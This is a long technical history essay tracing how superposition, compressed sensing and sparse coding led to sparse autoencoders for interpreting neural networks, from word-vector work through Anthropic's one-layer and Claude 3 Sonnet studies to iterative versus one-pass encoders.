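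3. Compressed sensing requires measurement directions with a suitable structure, such as restricted isometry. The toy model learns its directions and often ignores some features completely to make others easier to recover.
4. Features in the toy model differ in importance, so the network may recover some accurately at the expense of others.

The toy model's decoder is weaker than a general recovery algorithm, so it needs at least as many dimensions as the best such algorithm. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses this fact to turn compressed sensing's lower limit on measurements, $m \ge C\,k\log(n/k)$ for some constant $C$, into an upper limit on superposition.

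Among $n$ features that are each active with probability $p$, about $k = pn$ are active at once. Substituting this gives

$$m \;\ge\; C\,n\,p\,\ln\frac1p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{n}{m} \;\le\; \frac{1}{C\,p\,\ln(1/p)}$$

For features active one time in a thousand, $p\ln(1/p)$ is 0.001 × 6.9, so the limit on features per dimension is about 145 divided by the constant.

| Each feature is active | Features per dimension, if $C = 1$ |
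|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 4.3 |
| 1 time in 100 | 22 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 145 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | about 72,000 |

The proof doesn't give the value of $C$, so the table shows how the limit grows with sparsity, but not how many features a particular network can hold. For a fixed $p$, the limit on $n$ is proportional to $m$, even though exponentially many almost perpendicular directions fit into the space. This is because if each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features means more are active at once, and their interference accumulates.

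The theorem covers fewer networks than this argument suggests. It assumes that the network recovers every sparse input accurately and that $W$ has the restricted isometry property. A network that stores two features in opposite directions meets neither condition, because the features cancel when both are active at strength 1, leaving the hidden layer the same as when neither is present. Opposite pairs were among the most common arrangements in the experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to many of the trained networks. A network that makes errors on rare combinations of features might exceed the limit.

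Compressed sensing and the toy model also both show abrupt changes. In compressed sensing, the directions stay fixed and recovery of a whole vector fails, whereas in the toy model the best directions themselves change, one feature at a time. Elhage and co-authors called the parallel "suspicious" but couldn't say how the two are connected.

### Later work on capacity and computation

How many features fit depends on what counts as recovering them. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein changed the loss and report fitting dozens of features into two dimensions without any non-linearity, though they spent only about 30 hours on the work and say they aren't confident in it. A simple case shows why something like this is plausible. If only one feature is active and the task is just to name it, any number of distinct unit vectors will do, even in a plane, because the active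 feature's vector always has the largest dot product with the hidden vector. The original loss is stricter because it penalises every false output by its squared size. The claim that superposition needs a non-linearity therefore holds for that loss but not for every task.

Interference between features can be useful when they are correlated, although the original account treats it as noise for the network to filter out. If two features usually occur together, a positive overlap between their directions lets each one reinforce the other's output. In more recent experiments, some networks arranged features by how often they occur together, especially when training penalised large weights. Such arrangements produce clusters of related features and circular patterns, both of which researchers had already seen in language models. The compressed-sensing bound can't explain these shapes because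 it doesn't specify which features belong next to each other.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) rely on compressed sensing more directly in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They first use identifiability theory to show that a network trained to classify inputs represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation, assuming that training reached the best possible solution. They then cite compressed sensing to argue that sparse coding can recover those variables if they are sparse and outnumber the neurons. But nobody knows the directions in a trained network, so this second step is really dictionary learning, which needs stronger conditions.

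The theory of computation in superposition concerns what a network can calculate, rather than what an observer can recover. One construction uses an attention head, the part of a language model that determines which earlier positions in a text to draw on. Given a list of feature pairs, the head has to respond when one position contains feature $i$ and another contains feature $j$, for any pair $(i, j)$ on the list. A straightforward design can check about as many pairs as the head has dimensions. With features in superposition, the head can approximately check a number of pairs proportional to its own dimensions times those of the model's main activation vector. For a head with 64 dimensions in a model with 768, this is on the order of 49,000 pairs instead of 64. That is close to the number of weights in the head's comparison matrices, and one would expect a limit roughly there because each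 weight can store only so much information.

Unlike the absolute-value experiment, this construction combines features. Recovery theorems don't determine whether a network can compute such combinations, because a head can compute a yes-or-no property of a pair of features without recovering the full list. The construction is built by hand, so it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them.

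Superposition makes weights as well as activations harder to interpret. The toy model's equation also describes a one-layer circuit that should copy each feature, with $W^{\top}W$ as its weights. The diagonal entries copy the features, while the off-diagonal entries connect unrelated features and are nonzero only because the feature directions overlap. In a real network, it is not obvious which small weights are part of the computation and which are by-products of overlap, and it is unclear whether the by-products can safely be ignored.

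### Where the hypothesis came from

"Toy Models of Superposition", published in September 2022, draws on both sparse coding and compressed sensing. In the introduction, the researchers write that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and cite Donoho's paper on compressed sensing. They justify the sparsity of their artificial features with Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. In a footnote, they defend the use of $W^{\top}$ for decoding by "our intuition from compressed sensing", citing Candes and Tao. They thus use the older work to support the design of the experiment as well as to discuss its results, although any of these references could have been added when the paper was written up.

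The acknowledgements suggest where the technical part came from. They thank Piotr Indyk, who co-wrote *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, the source of the theorem in the appendix, and Alex Dimakis, who co-wrote another cited work, on compressed sensing with generative models. Indyk may have pointed the team to his own bound, though the paper doesn't say so. Like the credit to Schiefer and Drain, this would fit a team that noticed the resemblance to compressed sensing first and worked out its consequences later.

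"Toy Models of Superposition" had a looser link to neuroscience than to compressed sensing. It thanks Dan Yamins, who compares neural networks with the brain, alongside Indyk and Dimakis. It also cites a 2012 review by Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky for the idea that motivated Hillar and Sommer, that sparse activity passes through a bottleneck between brain areas. The team therefore knew of this idea by the time of publication. But they wrote in a footnote that they had found no term in the literature on distributed codes for their hypothesis that features are directions, and that this "may be due to ignorance on our part".

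Their account of the origins changed between versions. The first version gives "two separate origins" for superposition in neural networks. One is the line of work from polysemantic neurons to the 2020 essay. The other is *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), by Brian Cheung, Bruno Olshausen and co-workers, who asked whether one set of weights could store several independent models, so that a network could learn a new skill without losing an old one. Their method superposes whole models rather than features, and gives each model its own key, such as a random pattern of plus and minus signs. Applying a key to the inputs retrieves the matching model and turns the others into something like noise.

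Cheung's paper appeared the year before Olah and colleagues used the word "superposition" for neurons, and they thank Olshausen in their essay. They could have picked up the term through this connection, but no published account describes this, and the word was already common. Klindt and colleagues recount that Smolensky had defined superposition for neural networks in 1990. In his sense, a network uses superposition if it represents "A and B" as the sum of its representations of A and of B, which doesn't require more features than neurons.

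Elhage and colleagues later revised the passage on origins, thanking Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work the team had missed. They dropped the phrase "two separate origins" and named as the earliest reference work by Sanjeev Arora and co-workers, who proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings. Arora had earlier co-written the algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries described in the previous section, so this version of the idea did come from someone trained in dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues also added that Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of vectors.

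Goh also co-wrote the 2020 essay, so at least one of the people who proposed superposition in vision models had already worked on a sparse-coding version of the idea. That makes it hard to call the hypothesis a fully independent reinvention. However, the revised text describes the research on polysemantic neurons as running "in parallel" with Arora's and Goh's, and the essay's argument starts from a car detector rather than a theory of sparse vectors. The observation that prompted the hypothesis was new, but the published record doesn't settle whether Goh's earlier work suggested the hypothesis itself.

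Readers later told the team about other connections. One was to vector symbolic architectures, a family of models that represent symbols as long, nearly perpendicular vectors and combine them by addition. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), again including Olshausen, had called "computing in superposition" the distinguishing feature of these models more than a year before the absolute-value experiment. Readers also pointed out that mathematicians already knew the triangle in the toy model as the Mercedes-Benz frame. Elhage and colleagues note this in a list of work that they say they don't understand well enough to review in detail.

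Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, supplied a similar link for feature dimensionality, which Chris Olah had defined for the toy model. The team had noticed that the dimensionalities of well-packed features add up to the number of dimensions, but couldn't explain why. Zhang showed that for evenly spread directions, feature dimensionality is nearly the same as the leverage score, a standard measure in numerical linear algebra. This explained the sum, because leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix.

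## Dictionary learning applied to neural networks, from word vectors to language models

Researchers began applying dictionary learning to neural networks before the superposition hypothesis was proposed. From 2015, they used it to break down word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. By 2021 they had applied it to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

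### Word vectors

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word a vector, and words with similar neighbours in text get similar vectors. Each entry of such a vector means very little to a human reader. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) wanted representations closer to the word classes that linguists use. They fitted a dictionary and sparse codes to each of four published sets of word vectors by minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty.

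| Word vectors | Entries | Atoms | Zeros in the codes | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Skip-gram (word2vec) | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 68.1 | 74.8 |

The scores are averages over seven language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Some of the gain may come from vector length alone, because a classifier has more information to use when it gets 3,000 numbers instead of 300. Faruqui and colleagues tried two alternative transformations, but both kept the original length, so comparing against them doesn't rule this out.

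They also tested whether people could interpret the codes. Three judges saw five words at a time, four of which ranked highest on one entry of the code, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They averaged 71% accuracy on the sparse codes and 57% on the original vectors, compared with 20% for guessing. The test used the entries that varied most across the vocabulary, so it doesn't show how interpretable a typical entry was.

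Faruqui and colleagues plainly borrowed from sparse coding. They call their method by that name and cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the idea of an overcomplete code. But they wanted better inputs for other software, and they made no claim about why the original word vectors were so hard to read.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, did make such a claim. They argued that the vector for a word with several meanings is a weighted sum of the vectors its meanings would have had as separate words, with weights given by how often each meaning occurs. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" refer to clothing and the rest to a drawn match, then

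$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.75\,v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.25\,v_{\text{match}}$$

They derived this from a simplified model of text in which each passage has a topic vector, and words whose vectors point the same way are more likely to appear. To test it, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words of each pair with one made-up word, and trained new vectors. The GloVe vectors for the made-up words had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted mixtures when there were 1,000 pairs, and 0.77 when there were 30,000.

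The equation alone doesn't determine the vector for each meaning, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the vector for "tie". Arora and his co-authors therefore required different words to share atoms, so that the clothing sense of "tie" would use the same atom as "shoe" and "jacket". They used K-SVD to find about 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word. Their explanation for the mixing was new, but they wrote that the method for undoing it is "just sparse coding" and, like Faruqui, cited Olshausen and Field.

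Superposition in word vectors differs from the later hypothesis about activations because the vector for "tie" is the same in every sentence, so it always contains all of the word's meanings. An activation vector changes with each input and should contain only the features present in that input. For word vectors, sparsity means that a word has few meanings, while for activations it means that few features are present at a time.

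Goh's extension of the idea beyond word vectors, mentioned earlier, was an essay from the same year, *Decoding the Thought Vector*.

*SPINE* (2017), by Subramanian and co-workers, used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer, instead of solving for the codes directly. Its inputs were word vectors with random noise added, and its hidden layer produced sparse, non-negative codes. Subramanian and co-workers contrasted this approach with Faruqui's sparse coding. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) traces the design to lecture slides by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and to an autoencoder by Makhzani and Frey that limits the number of active units. Researchers therefore took the sparse autoencoder from machine learning and applied it to word vectors several years before interpretability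 researchers adopted it.

### One dictionary for a transformer

At every layer, a transformer gives each word a new vector that depends on the surrounding text. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to these vectors in BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. The four authors, including Bruno Olshausen, had first looked at individual neurons and found that these were not meaningful.

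They trained a single dictionary on all the layers. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction that one layer writes can persist in later ones. An iterative solver found non-negative codes under an L1 penalty. When updating the dictionary, they gave less weight to common words such as "the" so that these wouldn't dominate it. Training used 200,000 batches of 200 vectors, or 40 million vectors, and took about two days on one graphics card.

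Yun and her co-authors called the resulting atoms "transformer factors". In their subtitle, as in Olshausen and Field's paper, "superposition" means a weighted sum. Factor 30 separated the verb "left", as in "he left the building", from other uses of the word. At the input layer, its average activation was the same for both groups. By layer 4 the groups barely overlapped, and a simple classifier using only this factor scored 96.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3. The result is striking for a single factor, but it concerns one well-chosen word, and the classifier still needed labelled examples.

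Other factors responded to patterns that the researchers hadn't been looking for. One fired on measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". The share of its 200 strongest activations that fitted this description rose from 0% at layer 6 to 95.5% at layer 10. Another responded to runs of adjectives. Its activation was 9.5 on a phrase from an album review, 9.2 when the researchers swapped in other positive adjectives, 5.3 when they masked most of the adjectives, and 0 on an unrelated sentence. Editing the input this way is a better test than reading the top examples, because it can show that an interpretation is wrong.

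The size of the dictionary matters for the history, but published descriptions of it conflict. Bricken and colleagues call it undercomplete, with fewer atoms than dimensions. Yun and colleagues write that the number of factors is typically larger than the number of dimensions, "so that the representation is overcomplete", but they don't give the number in their method section or their appendix on optimisation. The factors they discuss in the main text are numbered as high as 322, which would fit either description. I'd go with the original paper because Bricken and colleagues don't explain their label, but the word "typically" is weak evidence for a priority claim.

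The method's origin is certain because one of its inventors was on the team. The reference list still contains nothing by Olshausen and Field, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a paper didn't draw on earlier work.

### Planted features and a surprise

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways of dealing with superposition: building networks that don't have it, finding the features afterwards with an overcomplete dictionary, or combining the two. They described the second as a fairly standard sparse coding problem.

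A few months later, Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun at Conjecture tried the second approach with about the simplest method available. Their autoencoder computes a code and rebuilds the input as follows:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Df$$

The matrix $W_e$ and the vector $b_e$ form the encoder, and the unit-length columns of $D$ are the learned directions. Training lowers the sum of the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and an L1 penalty on $f$. They introduced the autoencoder as a simple, scalable form of sparse coding and cited Olshausen and Field, Chen and colleagues, and Donoho, but didn't mention *SPINE* or the other work on word vectors.

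They first tried it on artificial data with 256 dimensions, built from 512 random directions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To measure recovery, they took each true direction's largest cosine with any learned direction and averaged these values. Over a fairly wide range of penalties, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true one. When the penalty was too small, it rebuilt the data well but found the wrong directions.

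Sharkey and his colleagues reported "slight surprise" at this success. They had thought the autoencoder might learn directions that were good for reconstruction but had little to do with the true ones, and other researchers working on the problem had also expected it to fail. They then pointed to theory that might explain the result, including a proof in a textbook by Wright and Ma. As they describe it, the proof concerns recovering combinations of features by L1 minimisation. That sounds like the compressed sensing problem, where the directions are already known, so it wouldn't explain why an autoencoder finds unknown ones. They also cited recent work by Whittington and co-workers showing that autoencoders recover true features under constraints that include sparsity and non-negativity.

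Olshausen and Field had recovered planted components from artificial images in 1996, and the inventors of K-SVD had counted recovered atoms in much the same way. Someone who knew that literature well would have expected some sparse method to work, though not necessarily one this simple. The Conjecture team had borrowed the general approach, but their surprise suggests that they rediscovered for themselves how well it could work.

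Their results on a real language model were much weaker. Real activations come with no known directions to compare against, so they had used the artificial data to develop indirect signs of success. One was that some atoms never become active once the dictionary is too large. Another was that dictionaries of different sizes agree if both are large enough. On the language model, even the largest dictionaries had no unused atoms, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. From this they very tentatively estimated that the model, which had 256 dimensions, had over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because readers took it too seriously, and said he strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained.

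Bricken and colleagues write that this work used a one-layer transformer, but the original experiment used a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and the post shows results for its second layer. Bricken and colleagues may have had a follow-up in mind, since they refer to "interim reports" in the plural. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post by researchers who replicated the artificial-data experiment, mentions a later update with promising results on "extremely small models".

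### Two teams in 2023

The replication led to a larger project, which Sharkey supervised. Logan Smith trained an autoencoder on one layer of another six-layer model, and then on its residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. Hoagy Cunningham used a language model to write and score explanations of the resulting features, and found the features substantially more interpretable than neurons. Cunningham and co-workers published the combined results in September 2023.

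Anthropic's team had meanwhile tried all three of the 2022 proposals. To build networks without superposition, they trained some in which neurons usually fired one at a time. This removed the superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings, so the team gave up on that approach.

Bricken and colleagues explain the failure with a network that has a single on-off neuron. Suppose each input contains one of four equally common features, and each feature determines the next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though no features overlap. This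 result depends on the cross-entropy loss that language models use. With squared error, the two arrangements can be equally good.

That left dictionary learning. The team chose an autoencoder over stronger solvers because it scaled better and because stronger solvers might find features that the network itself could not compute. They applied it to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran this network on 40 million passages and recorded the activation vectors for 250 tokens from each. They trained the autoencoders on about 8 billion of these vectors, 200 times as many as Yun and her colleagues had used. These autoencoders differed from Conjecture's mainly in that they subtracted a baseline vector from the input and added it back to the output.

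Many of the autoencoder's hidden units stopped responding to anything during training. The team periodically replaced the atom of each such unit with a data vector that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly, rescaled to length one. They call this "resampling" and credit it to Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton. It is very close to the replacement rule in K-SVD, but they don't mention that rule and instead compare resampling with an idea about how networks find good starting weights. They may well have come across the K-SVD rule, since they had experimented with classic dictionary-learning methods. Still, resampling is more likely to be a reinvention than the autoencoder itself, because anyone training such a model will run into unused atoms, and the remedy is natural.

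### Features compared with neurons

Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

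The feature also affects the network's output. Removing it from the activation vector makes the network worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding features at high values makes the network produce text that fits their interpretations. The autoencoder was not trained on the network's output, so these effects are independent evidence that a feature is more than a pattern in the data. Olshausen and Field could not have run such a test on photographs, because image patches do not feed into a later computation as a network's activations do.

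The team chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. They used three measures to test whether features in general were more interpretable than neurons.

| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median human score, out of 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy at predicting which tokens a unit promotes (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the best match in a second network | 0.72 | 0.46 |

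One author gave the human scores, rating 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing whether each was a feature or a neuron. The samples came from the whole range of activation, whereas Yun and her colleagues had mostly looked at the strongest examples, which can make a unit with several meanings seem to have only one. For the second measure, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, and a language model then used that explanation to judge unseen tokens. The second network in the last row had the same design and training data as the first but different random starting weights.

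The gap between features and neurons is large, but the comparison leaves out 460 of the 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and 292 were active less than once in a million tokens. Almost none of the very rare features were interpretable, so including them would have lowered the features' scores. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable, but more than half of all its features belonged to a rare group that he couldn't interpret.

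To check whether the dictionary's features simply reflected the text, the team shuffled the network's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. The richer features in the original dictionary therefore depend on what the network has learned.

To test how much the dictionary captured, they also replaced the layer's activation vectors with the rebuilt versions, which preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%. They warn against taking these percentages at face value, because they expect a long tail of rare features, each adding very little.

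### Features that split

Larger dictionaries divide features more finely. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to strings that decode to readable text, a distinction the team had not thought to look for. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing.

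Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that a network may store related features in tight clusters, which a small dictionary merges and a large one separates. Alternatively, the L1 penalty may favour specialised features, since one atom for "the in physics" gives a sparser code than separate atoms for "the" and "physics". They believe the network itself uses such combined features to some extent, because these features allow sharper predictions.

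This result fits poorly with the analogy to classical dictionary learning, where the data come from a fixed number of atoms. Bricken and colleagues accept that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-defined quantity. They also conclude that their earlier toy models, in which features were spaced roughly evenly, missed the important fact that real features gather in groups.

### Who credited whom

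The Conjecture team thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on their post, and he later replicated their artificial-data result at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while their own team was exploring them as one of several approaches. They describe the work by Cunningham and others as a parallel investigation prompted by *Toy Models of Superposition*. Sharkey also calls the two 2023 projects parallel, but adds that both used the method identified in his post or a slight modification of it.

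These accounts mostly agree. Conjecture published first, and Anthropic's team was already experimenting with related methods, but the two groups were in contact and their work wasn't fully independent. Sharkey estimated that the post had advanced the field by 0.1 to 4 months, so he evidently thought someone else would soon have done similar work.

Bricken and colleagues also present their work as part of a longer tradition and cite Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun. Interpretability researchers seem to have made most of these connections after they had already adopted the sparse autoencoder. The Conjecture post, which set the pattern for its use, cites the older mathematics and neuroscience but none of these four. Anthropic's case is less clear, because its team may have known the word-vector papers before starting. By the time of publication, the team had also received detailed comments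 from Bruno Olshausen, one of the founders of sparse coding, whom they thank in the acknowledgements.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, tested whether a method that had worked on a one-layer network would also work on a commercial model, using three autoencoders trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the parallel project, was by then at Anthropic and was a coauthor.

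| Features in the dictionary | Never active in 10 million tokens | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. Anthropic's researchers hoped that better training would leave fewer features unused.

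To choose the dictionary size and how long to train, they first measured how the loss fell as they used more computing power. The loss followed a regular curve over the range they tested, so they could plan the largest run from smaller ones. This method came from training large language models and has no obvious precedent in sparse coding. It also used the training loss as a proxy for feature quality, a proxy they admitted was imperfect.

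Some of the features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer network. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code, sarcasm or deception, and changing their strength changed the model's output in corresponding ways. The researchers warned that finding a feature for lying doesn't show that a model lies, since a model also needs to represent lies to process a story about them. They acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's actual computations.

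By 2026, Barez and colleagues could treat the sparse autoencoder as an established tool in their survey, despite failures on planted features, such as the one described earlier. Some researchers had by then gone back to signal processing and deliberately borrowed alternatives directly from it, such as the matching pursuit method in *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

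## Computing the code: iterative solvers and one-pass encoders

Even with a finished dictionary, finding which features are present in a new activation vector requires computing the vector's code. Classical methods solve an optimisation problem for each vector. A sparse autoencoder computes the code in one pass, with a matrix multiplication, a bias and a ReLU. This is called amortised inference because one trained function replaces the separate optimisation problems. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's codes fall short of the best sparse codes for the same vectors. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

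The one-pass encoder has the same form as the first step of an older iterative solver, so we can work out what the later steps would have added.

### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It tracks the residual, the part of $x$ that the code doesn't yet account for, which starts as $x$ itself. Each round works as follows.

1. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom, and choose the atom with the largest absolute value.
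2. Add that dot product to the atom's strength.
3. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the dot product, from the residual.

With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the true code (1, 0, 2) gives $x = (2.2, 1.6)$. The dot products are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, so the algorithm chooses (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a strength of 2.6. This is higher than the true strength of 2 because the atom overlaps with (1, 0), so its dot product includes part of that atom's contribution. The residual is (0.64, −0.48), and the next round gives (1, 0) a strength of 0.64.

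After two rounds the code is (0.64, 0, 2.6), which has the right atoms but the wrong strengths. A third round would remove the remaining error by giving the absent atom (0, 1) a strength of −0.48. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting both strengths in the second round, which gives the exact code, (1, 0, 2).

### ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) adjusts all the strengths at once. Ingrid Daubechies and co-workers analysed it in 2004. It minimises $\tfrac12\|x - Df\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$ for a fixed dictionary by repeating a gradient step and a threshold:

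$$u = f + \eta\, D^{\top}(x - Df), \qquad f_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \eta\lambda,\ 0)$$

The gradient step takes the dot product of the residual $x - Df$ with every atom and moves each strength in proportion to its atom's dot product, with step size $\eta$. This lowers the squared error but almost never makes a strength exactly zero. The threshold step, which signal-processing researchers call soft thresholding, then moves every strength towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and sets it to zero if it would cross zero.

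The gradient step contains the same terms as the fast loop in Olshausen and Field's model, including the competition between overlapping atoms. FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, is a version of ISTA that usually needs fewer iterations.

### From one ISTA step to the encoder

Suppose that no strength can be negative. The threshold then becomes $\max(u_i - \eta\lambda, 0)$, which is a ReLU applied to $u_i - \eta\lambda$. If the algorithm starts from $f = 0$, the residual is all of $x$. With a step size of 1, the first round gives

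$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^{\top}x - \lambda)$$

This is $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ with $W = D^{\top}$ and every entry of $b$ equal to $-\lambda$. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder has the same form, but its $W$ and $b$ are learned without these constraints. Subtracting a baseline vector from $x$ first only changes the constant $b$.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derive the encoder this way in *AbsTopK* and write that a principled derivation of sparse autoencoders from dictionary learning had been missing. For the ReLU encoder, though, the central step was more than ten years old. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng had already used features of the form $\max(0,\, w \cdot x - \lambda)$ to classify images, and Denil and de Freitas (2012) studied these features as a rough form of sparse coding in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding*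 (2014) credits Denil and de Freitas with this interpretation and gives the same one-step derivation. *AbsTopK* adds a common derivation that also covers the newer encoders.

### What a single pass misses

In the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, the code (1, 1, 0) gives dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A plain ReLU readout, with $W = D^{\top}$ and no bias, therefore returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). This identifies the right pair of directions but at half strength, because the two have a dot product of −0.5, which lowers each value from 1 to 0.5. With a negligible penalty, the next rounds of ISTA raise the strengths to 0.75 and then 0.875, approaching 1.

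When features have unequal strengths, the readout can miss one entirely. The code (3, 1, 0) gives dot products of 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so the readout is (2.5, 0, 0). The next round of ISTA subtracts the 2.5 units of $d_1$ already in the code. The remainder has a positive dot product with $d_2$, so the code becomes (2.5, 0.75, 0). This subtraction is known as explaining away, and a one-pass encoder can't do it.

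Doubling the weights would correct the result for the pair of equal strengths, but the encoder would then return twice the strength of a single active feature. No other choice of weights and biases is exact for every pair either, because the encoder applies the same first row of $W$ to every input. That row would have to be (1, 0.58) to read the strength of $d_1$ correctly when it occurs with $d_2$, and (1, −0.58) when it occurs with $d_3$.

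*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version. If two or more features can be active at once and compressed sensing guarantees recovery, a linear encoder followed by a simple non-linearity can't recover all the sparse codes, because its values before the non-linearity span no more dimensions than $x$ has. The theorem concerns every code of a given sparsity, so an encoder might still do well on the combinations of features that are common in practice.

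Training can reduce some of the interference by turning each encoder row away from its own atom. For the two atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both strengths exactly, because each row is perpendicular to the other atom. Bricken and colleagues found that three features for base64 text in their autoencoder had similar atoms but encoder rows that pointed further apart. In Neel Nanda's replication, the median cosine between a feature's encoder row and its atom was only 0.5. An overcomplete dictionary has too many atoms for each row to be perpendicular to every atom but its own, so the rows are a compromise that depends on which features occur together in the training data.

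### Trained encoders before interpretability

Machine-learning researchers had been training fast encoders for sparse codes since about 2006, mainly to recognise objects in images. *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2010; manuscript dated 2008) presents a method meant to avoid the computation needed to solve for each code. A page from NYU, where the three worked, describes the method as "a kind of auto-encoder". Its loss penalises the difference between the encoder's predicted code and the actual code. In the simplest version, the encoder applies a linear map, then a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function), then a trainable scale for each output.

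The same page explains that this simple encoder generally didn't predict sparse codes. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, therefore modelled their encoder on ISTA itself. One can rewrite the gradient step as

$$u = \eta D^{\top} x + (I - \eta D^{\top} D)\, f$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Their learned version, LISTA, runs a small fixed number of rounds and trains the two matrices and the thresholds instead of calculating them from $D$. The matrix in front of $f$ does the explaining away. Gregor and LeCun also built a version based on another solver, coordinate descent, and it reached the same error as the original with a tenth of the computation.

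If LISTA stops after its first threshold, the matrix that multiplies $f$ has no effect, and the encoder is again a linear map followed by a threshold. But LISTA uses a fixed dictionary, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and the encoder together. By 2012 Pablo Sprechmann and co-workers had trained LISTA encoders directly on the sparse reconstruction loss, without first computing the best codes. Ng's lecture notes on sparse autoencoders date from 2011, and Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder dates from 2013.

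Bricken and colleagues describe their encoder as "a linear, amortized approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms", so they knew how it related to iterative solvers by the time they published. I doubt they started from ISTA, since adding an L1 penalty to an ordinary one-layer autoencoder gives the same equation.

### Shrinkage

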